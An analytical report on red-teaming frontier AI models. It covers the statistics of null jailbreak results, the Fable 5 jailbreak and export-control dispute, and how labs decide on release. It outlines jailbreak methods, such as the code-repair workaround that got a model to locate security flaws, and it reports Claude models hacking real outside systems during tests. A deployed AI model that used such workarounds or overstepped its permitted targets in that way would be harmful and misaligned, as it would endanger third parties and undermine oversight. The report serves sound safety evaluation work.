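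Most of these results reached the public through the company's system card. For Fable 5, Anthropic published a statement written by the institute, including its warnings about how to read the results. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI described the institute's findings itself. It was candid about the failures, but readers can't tell whether the institute had attached similar warnings. OpenAI also keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and publishes a version without details that could help attackers.

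Readers can check a company's account of outside testing when the tester publishes its own report. METR published its full findings after measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to complete long software tasks. OpenAI's system card links to those findings and labels its own text as a summary. METR found so much cheating by the model that it did not consider its main measurement robust. OpenAI's summary included this and added that the cheating might reflect the model's improved persistence and ability to follow instructions. The system card offers only OpenAI's summary of the work by the four unnamed firms that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards.

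## What it shows when no jailbreak is found

In several of the tests described so far, the testers looked for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. This does not prove that none exists, because another week of work might have turned one up. But it can put an upper bound on how easy jailbreaks are to find, and that bound is easy to calculate under some simple assumptions.

### The rule of three

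Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, whatever happened in earlier hours. The chance that they find none in T hours is then e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of one per 100 hours, a team would find none in 100 hours about 37% of the time, and none in 300 hours about 5%.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate r when testers find nothing in T hours. The usual bound is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

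For 1,000 hours without a find, the bound is one find per 333 hours. For the estimated 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first bounty, it is one per roughly 1,570 hours. The low end of Sharma and colleagues' estimate, 3,242 hours, would make it one per 1,080 hours. These bounds are worst cases, and the true rate could be much lower or zero.

Participants in the later public demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The upper bound on the rate of finds from the first bounty implies an average of 2.4 in that time, so the rate could have been the same in both contests. If it was, a single find had a 44% chance of coming in the demo. If the borderline jailbreak counts as a second find, the chance of both coming in the demo was 19%. The prototype in the first bounty may well have been harder to break, since it refused far more traffic, but these two results are weak evidence of that.

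The same problem affects the comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where contestants found four universal jailbreaks in the oldest system and none in the final one. They sent 695,000 queries to the oldest system and only 198,000 to the final one. At the oldest system's rate, contestants sending 198,000 queries would find 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and they would find none about 32% of the time.

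The count of high-risk jailbreaks is somewhat better evidence. At the old rate, contestants would have found 3.7 in the final system on average, and one or fewer about 12% of the time. They found one. When the researchers replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, a detector inside the model combined with an external classifier stopped more of the attacks than either did alone. The final system is probably stronger, but most of the evidence for that comes from sources other than the zero result.

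### How long a test would have to be

Suppose a company wants to be 90% sure that attackers will find no universal jailbreak in their first H hours of work after release. If attackers find them at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none is e^(−rH), so rH can be at most 0.105. With r at its upper bound of 3/T, where T is the length of the test in hours, the test must last about 28 times H.

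Twenty-five attackers working one 40-hour week would put in 1,000 hours. Covering that much attack time would take about 28,000 hours of testing, or 14 people working full time for a year. The first bounty's 4,720 hours of testing would cover 166 hours of attack, or about four people working for a week.

The factor of 28 is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes the highest rate that the null result leaves plausible. Someone who considered every possible rate equally likely before the test would need a test only nine times as long as H. But past results give some reason for pessimism. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Some of these may not have been universal jailbreaks, but it would be odd to start by assuming that a new model probably has none.

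Prior expectations can matter as much as the test. Suppose a tester believes there is a 90% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak that takes 500 hours to find on average, and a 10% chance that it has none. After 1,000 hours without a find, the tester should still be about 55% confident that the jailbreak exists.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that every hour of testing is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, and that attackers after release work at the same rate as the testers. If either assumption is wrong, jailbreaks may be easier or harder to find than the bound suggests.

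Skill is probably the biggest problem. Suppose only one person in 100 could ever find a particular jailbreak. A contest with 183 active participants, the number in Anthropic's first bounty, would have a 16% chance of including nobody who could. If only one person in 1,000 could find it, that chance would be 83%. Extra hours from the same participants would not help if none of them had the necessary skill.

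Something like this seems to have happened with the third system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the bounty's contestants had missed. The bound understates the risk if the best attackers did not take part in the test, and overstates it if the testers were more skilled than the people likely to misuse the model, as may be the case when a novice seeks help with a biological weapon.

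The bound is also too optimistic because attackers share what they find. Timm and colleagues collected many of their jailbreak techniques from code repositories, forums and chat servers where people post methods and improve on each other's work. Bounty contestants who have signed confidentiality agreements and are competing for one prize have little reason to share, so several may waste time on the same failed approach. After release, one person can build an attack on another's partial success, and a finished jailbreak can spread to people who could never have found it themselves.

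Attempts within a test are rarely independent either. If testers send 1,000 prompts that are variations on 20 ideas, and the variations on each idea succeed or fail together, they have in effect made 20 attempts. The upper bound on the chance that a new idea works is then about 15%, not the 0.3% they would get by counting every prompt as a separate attempt.

People also learn as they go, so their success rate rises. In the February 2025 demo, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Assuming participants worked the same number of hours each day, the rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 1.2 passes on average for the remaining two days. Four individuals or teams passed in those two days. At an average of 1.2, four or more would pass only about 3% of the time, so the bound would have been too low. Successes were likely to come late because participants had to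 work through the questions in order and learned from the grader's feedback. The prizes that Anthropic added partway through may also have increased the effort.

Each repair changes the system being tested, so hours spent on earlier versions may not apply to the one released. If testers spend 1,000 hours on ten successive versions but only the last 100 on the released version, those 100 hours support a bound of one find per 33 hours, not one per 333. Adding up the hours from every version gives a bound that is too optimistic if a late change introduced a fault, and too cautious if each repair made the system stronger, because the earlier hours then tested weaker versions. The same uncertainty applies to stand-ins, such as the Opus 4.8 system that contestants attacked in the public bounty for Fable 5. After release, the company can keep making repairs and closing suspicious accounts, so a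 bound from a test in which the safeguards stayed fixed may overstate how long attackers could use a jailbreak they find.

In the first bounty, a technique that worked on nine of the ten forbidden questions counted as a null result. The software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog in February 2025, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection. Nine reports in that bounty were partial successes of this kind. The bound is much too optimistic when an attacker needs only one or two answers.

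A ten-question test may be too cautious for an attacker who needs correct help with dozens of steps, since a jailbreak that passed it could fail on an eleventh question. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model, based on their most successful contestant, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. That attacker would get detailed answers for all of a ten-step process about 0.6% of the time. They acknowledge that real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent.

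Most of these problems make the bound too optimistic. A company that reports one find per 1,570 hours has therefore measured how hard its system was to jailbreak for one group of people using one set of questions, and a different group could do much better.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The rule of three treats every failed attempt alike, whether it nearly worked or had no chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used near misses to forecast failures that a small test would not find.

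A model's answers vary, so a prompt it refuses 499 times may get a harmful answer on the 500th. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They measured it for a small set of prompts and looked at the highest values. A larger set is likely to include a more effective prompt, so the highest probability rises as the set grows.

This rise is fairly regular. If p is the probability for the best prompt, −ln p tends to shrink by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the made-up example below, it shrinks by a quarter each time.

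| Number of prompts | −ln p | Chance that the best prompt works on one try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably see no harmful answers. The forecast would still imply that some prompt in a set of 100,000 might work about once in 50 tries. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert p to −ln(−ln p), plot it against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

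The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. Forecasts from 900 prompts of the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, this fell to 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the most dangerous ones.

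Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

Many prompts that each rarely work can also be dangerous together. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of working, an attacker who tries them all once has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A company that tests only whether any single prompt works reliably would miss this risk.

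The method accounts for the fact that a test contains far fewer attempts than the model will face in use, but it does not address the other weaknesses of a null result. Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts after release would come from the same source as those in the test. A forecast based on one attack program's prompts is little help in predicting whether a person will succeed with a prompt the program would never write. Their simulated attackers also did not adapt to the model's answers. The deployments they simulated were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while popular models handle billions of requests a day.

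### Two opposite results for GPT-5.6

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026, days after its release, and found no universal jailbreak. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 where Timm and colleagues had found none.

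The teams counted different things. Timm and colleagues required a technique to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a subject, so one that worked on 60% of hacking requests would not count, even though a criminal could use it. They also graded only text replies to scripted messages, while the institute's jailbreaks worked on long hacking tasks. OpenAI has not published the share of requests on which the institute's jailbreaks worked, so outsiders can't tell whether those jailbreaks would have met the 75% threshold.

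The institute also had grey-box access and could revise an attack after every failure. Timm and colleagues used the same interface as any paying developer, and they had fixed their combinations in advance, so they could not follow up on an attack that almost worked.

Skill makes a large difference even when a red-teamer can't adapt each attack, as the success of the hand-picked combinations on Grok 4.5 showed. A similarly experienced red-teamer who could adapt each attack would probably do even better.

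OpenAI repaired the system between the tests, before release, so Timm and colleagues may have attacked a stronger version. But the institute expected similar jailbreaks to remain, so the repairs are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The model's settings don't explain it either. Timm and colleagues first screened GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning, and they say models are generally easier to jailbreak at lower levels.

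Both results can therefore be right. Finding no jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations puts an upper bound of three in 1,000 on the success rate of attacks of that kind, and finding none among 500 hand-picked ones puts it at six in 1,000. This is useful evidence about attackers who combine techniques they have found online. The institute's result deserves much more weight on whether a skilled team could break GPT-5.6, because the institute did break it.

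### Putting a price on a null result

Timm and colleagues also express their null results as a minimum cost. They imagine an attacker who takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. The attacker drops any combination that works on fewer than half, tests the rest on about 100 requests, and stops at the first one that proves universal. The expected cost is the price per request times the average number of requests per combination times the number of combinations the attacker has to try.

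For Grok 4.5, this came to between $102 and $206 in the four subjects where the researchers found universal jailbreaks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was between $307 and $581. Without the cheap first screen, the attacker would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5.

The researchers also correct for near-duplicates. Ten successful combinations that rely on the same trick are one weakness, which an attacker searching at random is less likely to find than ten separate ones. The correction measures how many techniques each pair of combinations shares, excluding those common to every combination. If ten equally effective combinations each share a third of their techniques with every other, the formula counts them as 2.5 distinct jailbreaks and multiplies the estimated cost by four.

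When no combination works, the researchers use the rule of three and assume that the search could have missed up to three successes. This gives a cost of more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every subject. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

That wording is too strong, because the rule of three gives a lower bound only on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent $1,420 would still have about a 10% chance of success. The near-duplicate correction does not help here either, because it applies only to combinations that succeeded. A thousand failures count as a thousand separate attempts, however similar they were.

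The same $14,200 appears for biology on Grok 4.5, which the researchers broke cheaply in the other four subjects. The figure therefore depends mostly on how long they searched, and a longer search that found nothing would have raised it without any change to the model. It also applies only to someone who searches at random with the researchers' tools. At $100 an hour, the six hours of expert time that the UK institute needed for GPT-5.5 would cost $600.

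Even so, a price is more informative than saying only that testers found nothing, because readers can compare it with the prices for competing models and a later test can prove it wrong. The ranking was also stable, with Grok 4.5 the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

### Is red teaming theatre?

Some critics doubt that these tests reveal much. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. They argued that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

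Feffer and colleagues' main complaint was that companies used the term "red teaming" for very different activities, often without saying what harm they were looking for or what would count as success. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to choose harms that were easy to produce, leaving harder ones untested. All six exercises found problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. The researchers suggested that conflicts of interest might keep internal teams from ever recommending this, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to make it happen.

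Others consider the tests too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that companies concentrate on technical flaws in the model and neglect much of what computer security has learned over decades. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who do red teaming at Microsoft, acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work.

Some of the 2024 criticism is now out of date. Tests for universal jailbreaks have a defined target, a fixed pass mark and often an estimate of the hours spent. OpenAI also delayed Astra while it strengthened the model's safeguards. Feffer and colleagues called red teaming necessary but perhaps insufficient. In every exercise they studied, it uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

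The companies reply that they never claimed their models were unbreakable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours, but that someone probably would eventually. The company aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce and to catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. OpenAI takes the same view of its own models.

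This is the right way to read a null result, and it answers the criticism that red teaming is theatre if the company gives enough detail to estimate the effort required. "Thousands of hours in total" is not enough detail, because it combines several teams and leaves out how long each spent on the released version. Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for every exercise that would fill many of these gaps. They cover which version the team tested, who took part, how much time and computing they had, and whether their resources matched those of a real attacker.

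The estimated cost of finding a jailbreak also has to be compared with what it is worth to the attacker. If a null result did show that finding one takes at least 333 hours on average, the labour would cost about $33,000 at $100 an hour. That would deter most people who are just curious, but a criminal gang that expected to extort $1 million from a hospital could still find it worth paying.

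## What was found after release

After a model is released, many more people attack it than a company could recruit for a closed test, and they choose their own targets. Their findings help check the testers' conclusions. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline three days after release because of a US government order about a jailbreak.

### Fable 5's first three days

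Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after thousands of hours of red teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said in its launch post that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The company began keeping all traffic on its strongest models, including that of business customers, for 30 days to help it catch successful attacks.

Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and claimed that a method using several AI agents had got useful answers from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the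 most dangerous uses. The company also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Some of those answers may have come from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users about the switch, but a screenshot might not show the notice. The two sides also defined a jailbreak differently. Pliny counted answers on restricted subjects, while Anthropic counted only meaningful help with something like a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Many readers saw only the claim that the model had been jailbroken. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" and did not mention Anthropic's objections.

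ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes a criminal on a Russian-language forum who claimed on 10 June to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. Even if the claim was true, the break would have been minor, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and the classifiers run separately from them.

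### Amazon's report and the export-control order

Researchers at Amazon made the discovery that led to the government's order. They gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers then manually turned the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

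Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with the White House by phone. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the ban the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

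Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's account, given the next day by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order, which it wanted to lift once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

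The government had reason to worry, because only the safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic had called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. A simple rewording had got past them within days, and officials may not have known how much more it could unlock. The news site Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

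In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. It supported government power to block unsafe models, but under a transparent legal process.

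The statement does not address Sacks's claim that Amodei refused an earlier request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, says only that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. That could describe a refusal, or a disagreement about whether the finding called for a fix. CNAS also says officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, whereas Anthropic understood that they had received only one.

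### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models and reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by using Fable 5 for these tasks.

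This is good evidence about the flaws that Amazon used, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the same request might also get Fable 5 to find flaws that the weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. Trying the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos can find would test that claim more directly, but Anthropic's account does not describe such a test.

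Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn reports that she thought the technique was simple but did not consider it a bypass, because repairing code is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good".

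An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a partisan opponent, and that hiring her as a reviewer might have helped bring on the order. Her technical argument does not depend on politics, but a review is less useful for settling a dispute if one side chose the reviewer.

By Anthropic's own rules, the finding seems slightly more serious than the company made it sound. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. The list rates finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and the classifiers block much of this only as a safety margin. It rates developing exploits as high-risk, and Fable 5 is supposed to block that. Most of Amazon's results were low-risk, but the exploit demonstration seems to have been high-risk. It probably helped attackers very little, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but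 the safeguards still failed to block the kind of output they were built to stop.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure comes from rerunning a known attack, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a different wording.

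The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, taking Fable 5 offline is harder to justify, but the public knows their opinion only from Anthropic's post.

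Events partly supported both sides. Sacks had said that the government would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw, and it did. Moussouris had warned that a fix would hurt defenders, and the new classifier did block more of their ordinary work. By September, Anthropic had decided to let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, which covered most of what Amazon had needed a workaround to get in June. This makes the original finding look minor, although the government could reply that in June nobody outside Anthropic had enough evidence to be sure it was minor.

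### Why the two results do not conflict

Before the release, testers reported finding no universal jailbreak. Amazon found a narrow jailbreak, which left the other kinds of hacking request blocked, so both reports can be true.

Findings like Amazon's were predictable from the closed tests, in which bounty contestants, Trajectory Labs and the UK institute all had limited successes against Fable 5's safeguards or similar ones. Anthropic had also said publicly that such jailbreaks would exist. But readers can easily take "no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours" to mean that nobody had got past the safeguards at all.

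The tests' design may still have made this weakness easy to overlook. The bounties required completed hacking tasks, so a contestant who noticed that the model would find flaws while repairing code had little reason to report it. Anthropic has not said whether any of its testers noticed it.

Later evidence is consistent with the finding that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 are rare. On 30 June, Anthropic said it still knew of none, and Timm and colleagues found none in July. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the announcement of that study, calls the accompanying standard "a floor, not a ceiling", because withstanding published techniques does not make a model secure.

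The bug-bounty firm 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Anthropic models and counted 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. Before release, an outside partner had tried 30 public techniques, and all of them failed. 0DIN may have succeeded because it had a larger catalogue or because it counted milder answers as successes. The firm also promotes its own scanning tool, so it has a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses. 0DIN blames Pliny's post for the suspension, while the other accounts trace the order to Amazon's report.

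When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of possible hacking jailbreaks and published its draft severity scale. It also promised to set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and to tell the government about significant findings. Outsiders can now report a jailbreak without going to the White House, but Anthropic did not commit to publishing how many reports it receives or how it rates them.

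### Attacks with released models

Attackers have done far more documented damage with older models. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an intrusion into Mexican government networks that began in December 2025. The hacker falsely claimed to be doing authorised security testing. Claude objected to some requests but ran thousands of commands on government systems after the hacker changed approach. The security start-up Gambit says the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

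Anthropic confirmed that the hacker had jailbroken Claude, but other parts of the story are disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach. Gambit says the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, but OpenAI says its models refused. According to TechRadar, Gambit later reported that the hacker had targeted nine agencies, continued until mid-February and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extensively. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it stood to benefit from publicity, but Anthropic's confirmation supports its central claim.

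Closed testing can miss attacks that use a second model, because each company usually tests only its own safeguards. An attacker who can switch between models needs only one of them to help at each step.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other serious cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. In separate attacks, criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks, so banning their own accounts would have done little to stop them.

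### Did closed testing miss a serious harm?

There is no public evidence that anyone has caused serious harm by jailbreaking Fable 5. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the period its report covers. The one case of misuse the report described involved distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. These findings are encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of that period.

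The harms caused by older models do not clearly show that testers missed something. The attackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it noted that at least one Opus model from that period, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. An attacker who used it for hacking did not have to beat a classifier, so the harm would reflect the company's decision about what to protect. A company may also have known of a weakness and released the model anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 when the UK institute expected to find more universal jailbreaks. Outsiders can tell these explanations apart only if the company publishes what its testers had found in that model.

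Anthropic has admitted to one clear miss, which concerned the models' own behaviour rather than a jailbreak. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests built by an outside firm. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

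Anthropic wrote that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. The case shows that real harm can come from a situation that no tester thought to create. The models ran without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests, and Anthropic later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so the case does not count against the red teaming of those classifiers.

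### What observers cannot see

One confirmed break proves that a safeguard can fail, but a lack of reported breaks is much weaker evidence that it works, because reports depend on how much misuse anyone detects. If attackers had carried out three serious campaigns with Fable 5, and Anthropic had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all three about 13% of the time. With a 20% chance of catching each one, it would miss all three about half the time. Nobody outside the company knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, and Anthropic may not know either.

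Victims may not notice an attack. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* describes how security researchers in OpenAI's bounty programme used a version of Claude Opus 5 meant for vetted professionals to take over an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and reach the company's private code. They tested the same flaw on other organisations for two months, and as far as they knew, only Shopify noticed. The researchers did not jailbreak the model, but a criminal who did might also go unnoticed.

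In the Mexican case, Gambit found the hacker's conversations with Claude in publicly available material while testing new ways to track hackers. If the hacker had been more careful, the public might never have learned that Claude was involved. Anthropic now keeps data from its strongest models for 30 days, which should help with such investigations, but it normally deletes the data after that. If a campaign came to light two months after it began, the earliest records might already be gone.

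Counts of detected misuse are also hard to interpret. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If that number doubled the next year, the cause could be more misuse or better detection.

Companies also judge many of these cases themselves. Anthropic decided that Pliny's examples were harmless and that Amazon's finding was minor. It may have been right both times, and anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat its comparison. But it changed its judgement of its own models' break-ins. In July, it described three of them as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed the fourth incident, which staff noticed while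 collecting transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. It has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently for at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Nobody has announced a similar arrangement for disputed jailbreaks, which would let an outsider check the company's claim that it found no successful attacks in its traffic.

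## How labs decide that a model has passed

After the testers report, the company decides whether the results are good enough to release the model. Many of the largest AI companies describe how they make this decision in a frontier safety framework, which lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections such a model needs. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul.

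Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the frameworks share, including plans for periodic updates and commitments to halt development if worrying abilities emerge before the protections are ready.

### Who decides, and on what documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes an existing bottleneck for attackers, for example by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful to them. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it judges that the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A Critical model needs safeguards that meet this standard during development as well.

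For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's staff set out the case for the safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, used the report in making its recommendation. The group cannot stop a release on its own, because OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject its recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

Anthropic works from two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, commits the company to test its models regularly against risk thresholds and publish the findings. Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it meets its legal duties in places such as California and the European Union. Under the 2024 version of the scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic says outside evaluators' findings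 also contribute to its launch decisions.

Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

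The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body within the company must find the argument adequate before general release, so Google DeepMind, like the other two companies, makes the final decision itself.

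### Where there is a pass mark

The numbers in these assessments mostly measure what a model can do. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, for example, the model competes with a free design program at designing DNA sequences. OpenAI treats a 90% win rate as a rough sign of a major jump in ability, and it chose that figure partly by surveying 20 outside experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 90%.

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgment. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured their effect on simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the one about simulated people would apply equally to a low score, which a company might accept more readily.

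Labs usually rely on judgment to decide whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI determined that GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, although one layer had become slightly weaker. In a test without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe biology prompts, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5. It also wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3%. This may be a reasonable tradeoff if the other layers catch the extra unsafe answers, but people could disagree about how much weakening is acceptable.

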